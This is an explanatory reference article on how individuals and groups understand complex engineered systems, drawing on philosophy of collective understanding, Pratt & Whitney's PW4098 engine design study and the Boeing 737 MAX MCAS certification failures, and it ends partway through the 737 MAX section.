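# Individual and distributed understanding of complex engineered systems, and what AI authorship changes

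## What it means for a person or a group to understand a machine

Airliners, processors, telephone networks and operating systems are complex engineered systems, meaning that they have so many parts, of such different kinds, that only large organisations can build them. No one person can explain every part of such a system. People trust these systems anyway, and a common explanation is that understanding is distributed among many people, so that every part has someone who understands it and those people can get together when something goes wrong. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether this is true, whether it is enough for safety, and whether it would still be true once AI systems write the software, since a part may then have no human author.

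*Individual understanding* means one person's understanding of a whole system. A group has *distributed understanding* of a system when its members understand it between them, though no member understands all of it.

### Bucciarelli's telephone

Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, asked in his book *Designing Engineers* (1994) whether anyone knows how their telephone works. At a conference on technological literacy, he had heard a sociologist report from a questionnaire that fewer than 20 percent of people do, and conclude that the nation was technologically illiterate. Bucciarelli began to worry about whether he belonged to the 20 percent, and then about what the question meant. *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, a post on the software engineer's blog Surfing Complexity, reprints the passage.

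Bucciarelli could dial a local or long-distance number, so he understood the telephone at the level of use. He could also picture the physics, in which a diaphragm vibrates with the voice and drives a coil through a magnetic field. But he wondered whether the sociologist knew the software, such as the algorithms that suppress echo and the heuristics that route long-distance calls. He asked the same about the network, in which rival companies share lines and signals travel by satellite, and about the organisation, with its operators, repair crews, investors and regulators. According to Penguin's description of *Designing Engineers*, Bucciarelli took part in two of the three design projects that the book follows and was a consultant to the other.

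A person can understand any one of these levels without understanding the others. A physicist who can calculate the current in the coil may be no better prepared than anyone else to understand the routing heuristics, and a regulator may know exactly why three companies share a line without knowing what a coil does. The meaning of "knows how it works" therefore depends on the level, and a survey of how many people know measures only how many understand one level.

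One reader could once understand the telephone itself. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, describes an old book that explained it completely, from Bell's telephone through the physics of magnetic forces to cross-sections of the improved models. The series then asks whether any of a cell phone's makers knows every facet of it. Surfing Complexity raises the same issue for software with the job interview question "What happens when you type a web address and press enter?" A good candidate can talk about network protocols for an hour and still know nothing about the modulation scheme in the laptop's Wi-Fi or the transistors that carry out the logic.

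### Understanding and knowing facts

A person can recite many facts about a machine without understanding it. Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, explains the difference in terms of abilities. Someone who has memorised the answers to an exam does well only until the questions change, whereas someone who understands the subject can put it in other words, recover from a mistake, apply it to a practical case, and say what would have happened if things had been different. On this account, understanding is having enough of the abilities that suit the subject. It does not depend on a feeling of insight, which an overconfident person may have and an expert may lack.

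*Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2019) sets a similar minimum. The person must represent the claim and the reasons for it, get it right, and *grasp* how the reasons support the claim. For grasping, Boyd draws on a list of abilities by the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a case that is similar but not identical to a familiar one. This last ability matters most to engineers, because a fault nearly always differs in some way from the familiar case.

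From here on, understanding a system means being able to explain how it works and why its makers built it that way, and to predict what a change or a fault would do. A technician may know that a relief valve opens at 8 bar. If she understands the valve, she can also say how a weakened spring would change that pressure and why the designer chose 8 bar rather than 12. The definition includes the "why" because people alter machines, and an engineer who knows how a part works but not what it is for cannot tell which alterations are safe.

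### All the detail, or the whole in outline

"Nobody understands a modern airliner" can mean that nobody knows every part in detail, which is plainly true. It can also mean that nobody can explain in outline how the parts interact, a much stronger claim that does not follow from the first. People who argue about whether anyone understands a system often switch between the two meanings.

Understanding comes in degrees, as Boyd stresses, and a person can have a great deal of one sort and little of the other. A metallurgist may know everything about one alloy in one turbine blade. A chief engineer may be unable to design the blade but know what happens to fuel flow, cabin air and electrical power if its engine stops. She works with *interfaces*, the agreed boundaries through which one part of a system affects another. She needs to know what each part takes in, what it gives out and how it can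 fail, but can leave its inner workings to others.

Outline understanding is more than a less detailed version of detailed understanding, because some questions about a whole can be answered only at the level of the whole. Delarivière remarks, in a discussion of brains and beliefs, that recounting the plot of a film pixel by pixel would be needlessly complicated and unrewarding, and the same applies to machines. But a person's outline can be wrong without their noticing. Surfing Complexity acknowledges that many software developers have fundamentally incorrect models of the processors that run their programs. Such a model works well enough until one part affects another in a way that the agreed interface leaves out.

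### What safety might require

One answer is that a single person must understand the whole system. Failures often arise between parts, and nobody is placed to foresee them without understanding both sides of the boundary. For a large system, this can only mean understanding in outline, since no one person understands every detail of any airliner now flying. Even then, the approach depends on that person's outline being accurate and on the same person still being there in ten years.

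Many engineers settle instead for collective understanding, in which each member of a group understands part of the system. A reader of the Surfing Complexity post says that you need to know only how the other parts are supposed to behave, and that when one doesn't, you report it to the people who know that part. Simon Wardley, who debated the matter with Adam Jacob and Bruce Perens in 2026, adds that comprehension must remain somewhere in the chain.

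One could also argue that safety requires only evidence that a system works, not an understanding of it. The best support for this view comes from W. B. Langdon's letter *The End Is Not Clear*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2023. Matt Welsh had written in the magazine that January that nobody understands how large AI models work. Langdon replied that the same was already true of large software systems, which can exceed a billion lines of code. No one person understands them, and because staff leave, neither the team that wrote a system, if it still exists, nor the team that now maintains it fully understands it. Yet, he noted, the world uses these systems every day and profits from them.

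Langdon's letter is a few sentences long and cites no study, and its claim depends heavily on what "fully" means. If full understanding means knowing every line in detail, a team can lack it and still know enough to repair a fault. Welsh answered that people can at least read source code and work out what it does, by hand or with analysis tools, whereas a large AI model is a mass of numbers that no one can read in this way. The distinction is sound, but it concerns what people could come to understand, and Welsh did not refute Langdon's claim about what they understand now.

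Daily use is real evidence, but it has a limit that Langdon does not discuss. A long record of good service covers only the system as it was, under the conditions it has already met. When somebody changes a part or a new condition arises, people need either new evidence or somebody who can answer a "what would happen if" question.

### Taking an expert's word

Distributed understanding works only if the members of the group can rely on one another, and most of them cannot check what they are relying on. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the standard account of this situation. Person A has evidence for a claim. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that B is then rational to believe the claim, even if B could never carry out the inquiry, judge its merits or follow the evidence. However, B's reasons show only that A knows what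 he is talking about, and they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of people relying on one another in this way therefore supports a claim only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence.

His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, on the production of charmed particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. Physicists and technicians spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places searched the photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory as the result might require, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the apparatus.

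Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows the result and lets the reader choose. Either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community is the knower, and its members may say "we know" but not "I know". Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but argues that B, who relies on A, does have some evidence, which removes the apparent paradox. Who is right makes little difference for engineering, because Hardwig notes that most of his argument requires only that B's reasons depend on A's, and Almassi does not dispute that.

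Because others depend on A's word, A must actually have carried out the inquiry. Hardwig also lists the grounds on which a layman may reasonably refuse to defer: the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, will not admit a mistake because it would damage his standing, is covering for his colleagues, or has given in to pressure from them. These faults matter less among equals, who can test the argument and detect them, than they do for B, who cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls B's exposure to lies and honest error the Vulnerability Problem. A software engineer who takes a fatigue limit from a metallurgist is in B's position, however good she is at software.

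Hardwig's account deals with single claims, which leaves a gap that matters for machines, because a claim can pass from A to B without the understanding behind it. B now knows the fatigue limit but cannot say how it would change at a higher temperature without asking A. Peter Ludemann gives an example in a comment under the Surfing Complexity post. In 1977 he was part of a team at the telephone research company BNR that was building an all-digital switch, the DMS-100. The programmers tried to fit a century of telephone engineering into a tidy set of abstractions, and failed. The company then borrowed a veteran engineer named George. All day long, programmers went to his office, described a sequence of signals between two old devices and asked what happened next. George thought about it or consulted his shelf of binders, then told them. They put his answers in the code, but still had to ask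 him each new question.

### Can a group understand what no member does?

Philosophers disagree about whether a team that succeeds in this way literally understands the problem. Their usual example comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's 1995 study of ship navigation, which Boyd quotes. After a serious malfunction, the crew of the USS Palau brought the ship safely to anchor. Hutchins credits the bridge crew's seamanship but insists that nobody on the bridge, whether the captain, the navigator or the chief who supervised the navigation team, could have done it alone. In his view, the thinking took place partly in individual heads and partly outside them, an idea known as *distributed cognition*.

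Boyd thinks that such a group can understand in its own right. He first argues against the simpler view that a group understands something when most of its members do. Suppose two historians each partly understand why Rome fell, one through barbarian invasion and the other through corruption, and both causes were real and sufficient. The pair has no agreed explanation to offer, so it lacks the partial understanding each member has. Relying on a majority also creates a second problem. Suppose three people believe an event happened, and one accepts only the first of its two causes, another only the second, and the third both. A majority accepts each cause, but only one person accepts the full explanation, so whether the group accepts it depends on whether you count support for each cause or for the whole explanation.

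Boyd himself proposes that a group grasps something when its members hold the relevant reasons between them and rely on one another. Each must recognise that they are contributing to a shared goal and could not reach it alone. He compares two car repair shops with equally skilled specialists. In the first, the mechanics trust one another to have done their part. In the second, they distrust one another, work haphazardly and keep rechecking each other's work. If a car makes a noise because of a combined fault in its brakes and alignment, Boyd expects the first shop to be able to explain the noise and the second only to stop it. In large organisations, he allows that teams can rely on one another, so that not everyone has to rely directly on everyone else.

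The opposing argument appeals to economy. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, holds that when we say a group solved a problem, we need only suppose that several agents brought about the result, even if no member could have managed it alone. We don't need to suppose that the group is a further agent. On this view, only the individual members of the Palau's crew did any thinking. Boyd replies to a related objection, that groups produce understanding but do not possess it, by arguing that somebody must possess it and no single mechanic does, so the shop does. But this assumes that there is a single complete understanding for someone to possess, and Ludwig can say that there are several partial ones, well coordinated.

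Delarivière asks what it would take for talk of a group's understanding to be more than shorthand for its members' understanding. He imagines a class of experts and non-experts who each add their own answers to a single exam paper. Nobody would credit the class itself with understanding. He then imagines a planet on which every inhabitant plays the role of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet passes the exam, whatever its inhabitants think about the questions. Delarivière sees no good reason to deny that the planet understands if we say that the human expert does. The two cases differ in how easily one can trace what the group does back to what its members believe. Where this is easy, the group's understanding is just that of its members. He leaves open whether it is hard enough in any real group for the group itself to count as understanding.

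A well-run engineering firm, with a named owner for every part, probably does not, which is good for safety. If investigators can trace an answer to the person who gave it, they can question that person. The more a group resembled Delarivière's planet, the less useful it would be to ask anyone in it why the machine had failed.

In Boyd's repair shop example, the mechanics who recheck each other's work come off badly mostly because they are slow and do not talk to one another. In a brake factory or an aircraft hangar, people pay for an independent second check as a precaution. Trust alone would not find the noise either. If each specialist in the shop where mechanics trust each other inspects one part, finds it sound and assumes that the rest is in order, nobody will find the combined fault, because finding it requires somebody to consider the brakes and the alignment together.

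### Five tests, and a water tank

The five tests that follow are this reference's own yardstick for comparing systems. No regulator or standard sets them out in this form.

1. Coverage: at least one person understands every part that matters.
2. Integration: somebody understands how the parts act on one another.
3. Access: others can find the people who understand a part, and ask them in time.
4. Answerability: those people vouch for what they say, and answer for it if it is wrong.
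5. Recovery: if understanding has been lost, people can rebuild it from what remains.

An invented example shows how they can differ. A clinic gets its water from a roof tank that holds 1,000 litres. A pump fills the tank, a sensor measures the level, and a small control program turns the pump off when the sensor reports 950 litres and on again when the level drops. To keep ripples from switching the pump on and off, the sensor reports a new level only after the water has stayed at or past it for 30 seconds. The pump delivers one litre a second, so with the taps closed the water rises another 30 litres, to 980, before the pump stops. Then the clinic replaces the pump with one that delivers two litres a second. The new pump adds 60 litres after the water reaches 950, so ten litres overflow and leak through the ceiling.

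The group had complete coverage of the system but lacked integration. A plumber understood the pump, an electrician the sensor and a programmer the controller, and all three parts did what their makers intended. However, nobody multiplied the delay by the flow and compared the result with the 50 litres of spare room. That required three numbers and a reason to put them together, not knowledge of motor windings or code. One person with an outline of the whole system could have done it. The three specialists could also have worked it out by talking, if one had mentioned the new flow rate and another the delay.

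Suppose the plumber does have a suspicion, but it is Saturday, the new pump is ready to start, and the electrician has moved abroad and reads his messages only on Tuesdays. The electrician has the understanding, but the plumber can't get it in time, which is a failure of access. Or suppose the electrician answers the phone and says that the sensor reacts more or less at once. The plumber still needs to know whether he measured that or is guessing to avoid looking foolish. Brendan Gregg, a former Netflix colleague of the Surfing Complexity blogger, used to question job candidates until they reached the limit of their knowledge, to see whether they would admit it or bluff. Answerability requires the electrician first to admit what he doesn't know, and then to put his name to his answer and face the consequences if the ceiling comes down.

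If nobody can find the electrician, the programmer can still find the 30-second delay by lifting the float by hand and timing the response. The reason for the delay is harder to recover, unless the logbook has a note about ripples. Without that note, she may well fix the overflow by cutting the delay to one second, and the pump will then switch on and off with every ripple until the motor fails.

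The clinic could also have relied on evidence instead of understanding. Four hundred fills without a spill were strong evidence, but only about the old pump. Watching the tank during one fill with the new pump would have exposed the fault before anyone had worked out the cause, as long as someone suspected that changing the pump was a reason to watch.

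## A jet engine designed by many teams

Nobody at the clinic combined three numbers, and the designers of a large jet engine have thousands to combine. *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) recorded which teams compared their numbers and which did not on the PW4098, an engine that Pratt & Whitney developed for the Boeing 777.

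In such an engine, a fan draws in air, two compressors squeeze it, a combustor burns fuel in it, and the hot gas turns two turbines that drive the fan and the compressors. Those are six of the eight systems into which Pratt & Whitney divided the PW4098. The other two, mechanical components (such as the main shaft) and externals and controls, run through the whole engine. The eight systems had 54 components, each with its own design team, so the organisation chart was close to a diagram of the engine. Programmers call this resemblance Conway's law when they find it in software. Six more teams looked after the engine as a whole.

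The PW4098 was the third generation of its family. According to Sosa's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing the Effects of Product Architecture on Technical Communication* (2000), the engine's components were on average 60 percent redesigned, and about 80 percent of the organisation had also worked on the second generation. Everyone worked on one floor of one building. Distributed understanding should work under these conditions if it works anywhere.

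### The design structure matrix

A *design structure matrix* is a square table that lists the same parts down the side and along the top. A mark in a cell means that the part in the row depends on the part in the column. In the clinic's water system, the pump depends on the controller, which switches it on and off. The controller depends on the sensor for the water level. It also depends on the pump, because stopping at 950 litres is safe only if the pump is slow enough.

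A second table of the same shape can record conversations, with a mark wherever the person responsible for the row asked the person responsible for the column for technical information. Suppose the plumber asked the programmer about the switching signal, the programmer asked the electrician about the sensor, and nobody asked the plumber about the flow. Suppose also that the electrician asked the plumber where the inlet pipe would go, because falling water makes ripples. Nobody had listed that dependency. Laying one table over the other gives this:

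| | Pump | Sensor | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | – | neither | both |
| Sensor | contact only | – | neither |
| Controller | interface only | both | – |

The clinic flooded because of a case in the "interface only" cell. A conversation that revealed something missing from the list belongs in the "contact only" cell.

For the engine, Sosa and colleagues filled in the first table by interviewing design experts who knew its architecture well. They distinguished five kinds of dependency: spatial, structural, energy, material and information. The experts scored each kind from +2, if the component could not work without it, to −2, if the designers had to prevent it. Vibration that passes from the fixed vanes of the low-pressure turbine to its spinning blades, for example, is an unwanted dependency. The strength of an interface is the sum of its five scores without their minus signs:

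strength = |spatial| + |structural| + |energy| + |material| + |information|

The researchers ignored the minus signs because a harmful effect needs as much attention as a necessary one. A required alignment (+2), a destructive vibration (−2) and a helpful airflow (+1) would add up to 5. The researchers called an interface strong if it scored more than 4 and weak if it scored 4 or less.

For the second table, they surveyed key members of 57 of the 60 teams about the detailed design phase, which lasted ten months according to INSEAD Knowledge's *When Internal Networking Undermines Innovation*. Respondents rated how often their team had dealt with each of the others and how critical the information was. On the scale in Sosa's thesis, a routine exchange once a month or less counts as zero, so two teams may have spoken even if their cell is empty.

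### Where the teams did not talk

The engine's 54 components make 2,862 ordered pairs. The experts identified interfaces in 569 of them, and the component teams reported contacts in 423. In 349 pairs there were both. The teams never directly discussed the other 220 interfaces (39 percent), and the experts knew of no interface for the other 74 contacts (17 percent). Sosa and colleagues note that the two tables agree in 90 percent of cells, but most of those cells are empty in both. Of the 643 pairs marked in at least one table, only 54 percent are marked in both.

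The gaps were mostly between groups, where a group means the teams working on one of the eight systems. The counts come from the thesis:

| Interface | Total | No direct contact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group, strong | 135 | 17 | 13% |
| Same group, weak | 96 | 27 | 28% |
| Different groups, strong | 115 | 53 | 46% |
| Different groups, weak | 223 | 123 | 55% |

Teams in the same group were much more likely to discuss a strong interface than a weak one, but for teams in different groups the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected teams to make the effort to discuss the most important interfaces across groups, and the data did not support this. When the researchers later asked why, engineers confirmed that they had mistaken many strong interfaces with other groups for weak ones and had made no plans to deal with them.

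This mistake was easier to make because the PW4098 was derived from an earlier engine. The dimensions at many interfaces were meant to stay the same, but the forces and heat crossing some of those interfaces changed. Teams within a group tended to find out because they dealt with the same neighbouring teams and heard about changes from them. Teams in different groups had fewer chances to hear about them.

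How much these go-betweens helped is uncertain. Simple tests in Sosa's thesis linked them to missing direct contact between groups but not within them. In the 2004 paper's statistical model, which allows for clustering in the contacts, the effect appeared only within groups. Sosa, Gargiulo and Rowles (2015) argue in *Can Informal Communication Networks Disrupt Coordination* that go-betweens can also do harm, because sharing a third team may cause mismatches between how much two teams talk and how much their work requires.

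Modularity made teams less likely to discuss the interfaces between their systems. A modular system has most of its outside interfaces with a few adjacent systems, so its designers can work largely by themselves, which engineers usually consider an advantage. In the paper's online supplement, Sosa and colleagues report that teams discussed only 36 percent of the interfaces between two modular systems, compared with 54 percent of the cross-group interfaces that involved the shaft, the controls or another part of the two distributed systems. A team that needs oil from a system running through the whole engine has to keep talking to the people who design it, while a team whose interfaces are mostly with one neighboring system can go for months without needing to contact that system's designers.

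People in the same group talk often, so many of their contacts would coincide with an interface even if they weren't discussing it. After adjusting for this in the model, contacts between groups matched the interfaces more closely than contacts within groups did. Even so, the teams on either side of 176 cross-group interfaces had no direct contact.

Most of the missed weak interfaces only slightly reduced performance or durability, though this can still add up to large service costs over an engine's 25 to 30 years. Two missed strong interfaces, both between modular systems, had far worse consequences. One caused excessive loads that badly damaged hardware in early development tests, so engineers had to redesign the components and rebuild the test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, which nobody discovered until the first engines were in service.

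Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent this. Its teams shared a Component Requirements Document, which broke the engine's requirements down by system, and they had to keep it up to date. A low-pressure turbine team saw that a test requirement for the fan would send high loads through the whole engine, and arranged to meet a fan team. In two other cases, teams met the requirements as written and saw no need to talk to each other. If they had talked, they would have found further loads that the document did not mention.

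By the tests in the previous section, the PW4098 had excellent coverage, since every component had a team, and good access, since the right person was on the same floor. It lacked integration in places, where the teams did not know that there was anything to ask about.

### The teams that had no component

Six teams worked on integration full time. One dealt with rotordynamics, the behaviour of the spinning parts, and another with secondary flow, the air that cools and seals the engine instead of producing thrust. Because the six teams talked to almost every other team, Sosa and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

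The integration teams could have filled the gaps by carrying information between teams that did not talk. Sosa tested this in his thesis by counting the possible routes through an integration team for each pair without direct contact. Among these pairs, those with an interface had no more routes than those without one. The test is weak because a team that talks to nearly everybody provides a route between nearly every pair, so the number of routes varies little. It also does not measure what the integration teams worked out for themselves, which was their job.

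Still, they missed two strong interfaces. After the study, Pratt & Whitney's managers set up dedicated teams, or widened the duties of existing ones, for particular interactions in the next engine. One team handled the loads that run through the engine when a fan blade breaks off, and another handled the effect of the burner's temperature pattern on the parts behind it. The managers also made these teams responsible for the interfaces that had caused the costly problems.

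This kind of work requires a coarse understanding of the whole engine. An engineer has to know that the fan's loads reach the turbine to see that a fan test matters to the turbine. The turbine team that called the meeting knew this, so such knowledge need not be limited to integration engineers.

Coarse understanding also has errors that only people who know the details can correct. Experts with a view of the whole engine drew up the list of 569 interfaces, but they missed some. Of the 74 contacts that matched nothing on their list, 25 were between modular systems, and many of those concerned real interfaces. Before any test had been run, some teams found these interfaces by using their experience of earlier engines to work out how loads and pressures might travel. But the experts also knew of 220 interfaces that the teams on either side had not discussed.

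The study covers one engine at one company. It shows where understanding was missing and the consequences of two of those gaps, but it can't show how much worse the outcome would have been without the six integration teams, because it has no comparison engine built without them.

### Parts that a firm buys in

All of these teams worked for one company, but engine makers also buy components from suppliers. In *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied engine control systems and found that firms whose products combine many technologies need to know more than what they make themselves requires. They can't leave all the knowledge about a component to its supplier.

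They give two reasons. The technologies in a product advance at different speeds, so one part can get ahead of the others. Parts also affect one another in ways that nobody can predict when signing the contract. Suppose a supplier offers a new electronic controller that meets its specification and adjusts the fuel much faster than the old one. The supplier may have no way to know whether the compressor can withstand such sudden changes, because that depends on the rest of the engine. If the engine maker has let its knowledge of controls lapse, it may not think to check.

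Prencipe (2000), in *Breadth and Depth*, argues that engine makers need a deep understanding of the inner workings of bought-in components, because they have to specify, assess and test them and fit them into the engine. A chief engineer can therefore leave a part's inner workings to others only if somebody at her company can tell whether the supplier's account of the part is right. An engine maker with its own controls engineers can question that account, unlike Hardwig's layman, who has to take the expert's word.

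Aeronautics in general shows the same pattern. In *Exploring the Miracle*, Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe used patents to trace what firms know about airframes and instruments, and concluded that the firms that integrate the systems must have the broadest knowledge. Patents are a rough guide, since they record what a firm has invented, not what its current staff can explain. Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi (2025) find that engine technology has become more complex and interdependent, and expect this to increase the advantage of integrators with a broad range. All of this evidence is about what leading firms do, and it would be stronger if someone had also followed the firms that let such knowledge go and counted their failures.

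### Missed conversations and car repairs

Two expensive faults in one engine could be bad luck. In *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010) looked for a pattern across the many subsystems of cars developed at a major car company. They mapped how the parts connect and how the engineers communicate, then compared the mismatches between the two networks with warranty repairs.

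Subsystems had more quality problems when their engineers communicated less than the connections between the parts required. Problems were most common in subsystems with a moderate number of connections, not in the most connected ones. One plausible reason is that everybody worries about the most connected subsystems and the least connected need little coordination, while those in the middle have many interfaces but get little attention.

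The study links missing communication to faults that customers noticed, which the PW4098 case could not do. However, the link is an association. A late or difficult subsystem might have both poor communication and many repairs, in which case more meetings would not have prevented all of those repairs. Warranty claims are also far more often about rattles than about dangers to life, so the result is better evidence about general quality than about safety.

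### Downer's case for slow change

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer disputes the assumption behind this account, that aircraft are reliable largely because engineers understand them. He argues that airliners are reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from long service, including from crashes. In his view, neither the engineers' understanding nor their tests could have delivered such reliability on their own.

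He is plainly right about the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that critical computer-controlled systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. If an hour of flight counts as one demand, 500 aircraft each flying ten hours a day would need almost 550 years to reach a billion, far longer than any test programme could run.

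Bloomfield and Rushby agree that tests cannot establish such a low failure rate, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that engineers need near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Downer could reply that people cannot tell when their understanding is nearly complete, and the PW4098 supports him. Its experts did not know that their list had gaps, engineers mistook strong interfaces for weak ones, and one serious fault went unnoticed through design and testing and was discovered only in engines already in service.

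The best reply to Downer starts from the 550-year figure. If a whole fleet cannot fly a billion hours on one design, that design's service record cannot establish its failure rate either. The record has to include earlier, similar designs, and somebody has to understand the designs well enough to judge which are similar enough. On the PW4098, some interfaces kept their dimensions while the loads through them changed, so a person comparing drawings would have thought the old record still applied.

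Learning from service also takes understanding. When a component wears out early, engineers still have to find the cause, which may be in another system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail because parts that each work as specified interact in a way nobody expected. Their examples include the 737 MAX crashes involving its MCAS software. In such failures, thousands of hours of data from one part may not reveal the cause.

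The reply shows that a service record is of little use without people who can interpret it, but not that their understanding would have been enough without the record. On the PW4098, service exposed a fault the engineers had missed, and they then worked out what to do about it.

The two accounts differ most about systems that change quickly. On Downer's account, every substantial change makes part of the record worthless. The imaginary fleet would fly about 36 million hours on a design that stayed the same for 20 years, but only about 150,000 on each version of one that changed every month. Reliability should therefore fall as the pace of change rises, however good the engineers are. If reliability depends on understanding instead, quick change is safe as long as people keep the list of interfaces up to date and the affected teams talk to one another. Failures should then cluster at interfaces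 that changed without such a conversation, especially those between groups.

A fair test of Downer's claim that the pace of change matters more than understanding would compare two systems that change equally fast, one whose makers understand it well and one whose makers do not. If both failed equally often, Downer would be right. The PW4098 cannot settle the question because most of the people who had worked on the previous engine were still there to explain that engine.

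## The Boeing 737 MAX and knowledge split between teams

Like the PW4098, the Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an older machine, and its designers relied on much of what they knew about the older one. Pratt & Whitney lost hardware because of the interfaces it missed. On the 737 MAX, a control function called MCAS acted on false readings from one sensor and forced down two airliners within five months, killing 346 people.

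The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had approved the aircraft, asked a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how the flight controls had passed certification. The panel was called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, and its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), relies mainly on technical documents. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records, including Boeing's emails and minutes. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is often prosecutorial.

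### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing needed to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus and chose to put larger engines on the existing 737, the 737 NG, instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, and the NG's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up.

This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. With the nose already high, adding thrust now tended to raise it further. Pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back in a tightening high-speed turn, a manoeuvre the FAA requires in testing. The rules require a smooth response. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

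The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), ran in the flight control computer. When the measured angle of attack was too high and certain other conditions held, MCAS pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by turning the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail.

Every 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had made MCAS part of the speed trim system, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser and had a single channel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS therefore did not compare the sensors and had no limit on its authority that matched the harm it could do.

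The safety calculation made a simple design easier to accept. A failure in the "hazardous" class had to have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing counted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of flight conditions, which left the equipment to meet only one in ten thousand:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The panel remarked that this was not the industry's standard way to show compliance.

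MCAS also became stronger during development. The original version worked only at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft handled poorly near the stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions. Slower airflow exerts less force on the tail, so the stabiliser has to turn further for the same effect. According to press accounts in 2019, one activation could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees in the original design and up to 2.5 degrees in the revised one.

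The panel gives the stabiliser's speed as 0.27 degrees per second, so the original 0.6-degree movement would take about two seconds and the revised 2.5-degree movement about nine. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds. By then the original MCAS would have stopped by itself, but the revised version would have moved the stabiliser a little over one degree, less than half its full movement. Safety therefore now depended on the pilot responding as quickly as Boeing assumed.

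### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the spare cockpit seat, recognised what was happening and told them to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention the switches or the moving stabiliser.

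Another crew flew the same aircraft the next day as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and 13 minutes into the flight the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Three pilots had known how to stop MCAS the evening before, but that information was not in the log for the next crew to read.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser, without mentioning MCAS. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a 737 MAX, began to give false readings after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

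The emergency was still difficult for pilots who knew about the switches, because the switches also disable the electric trim that pilots would otherwise use to bring the stabiliser back. Pilots then have to turn a wheel by hand, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that the force needed to turn it grows with speed and with the distance the stabiliser has already moved.

### Who knew what

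Boeing's flight controls engineers knew how MCAS worked, what inputs it used and how they had changed it. They did not think of it as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had an MCAS. The panel thought the differences between the two versions were important enough that Boeing should have pointed them out to the FAA.

Each team assessed the safety of the system it had designed. The assessment of MCAS stopped at the third revision of its requirements, which covered only high-speed flight. The fourth revision added low-speed flight, and the FAA certified the aircraft with the fifth. Boeing's engineers had judged high-speed flight to be the critical case and saw no reason to update the assessment.

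A separate analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only one case, the worst, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives false readings. Boeing had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody used the analysis to examine the effect of false readings from one sensor alone, which is what happened on both flights.

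In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not keep the aircraft from flying too fast. Boeing recorded this in an internal coordination sheet in 2015 and repeated it in updates until 2018. The same sheet gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. According to the panel, the FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, while the details stayed in sheets like this one.

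Some Boeing employees also worked for the regulator. US law lets the FAA delegate approvals to qualified people at the companies it regulates, and most aviation authorities do something similar, because the companies have the expertise. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then passed them to Boeing's organisation.

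In December 2015 one of these authorised representatives asked by email whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS or whether something checked the reading. In June 2016 a representative raised concerns about false readings and pilots' ability to cope with repeated MCAS activations. The House committee found that colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly, and that nobody passed them to the FAA.

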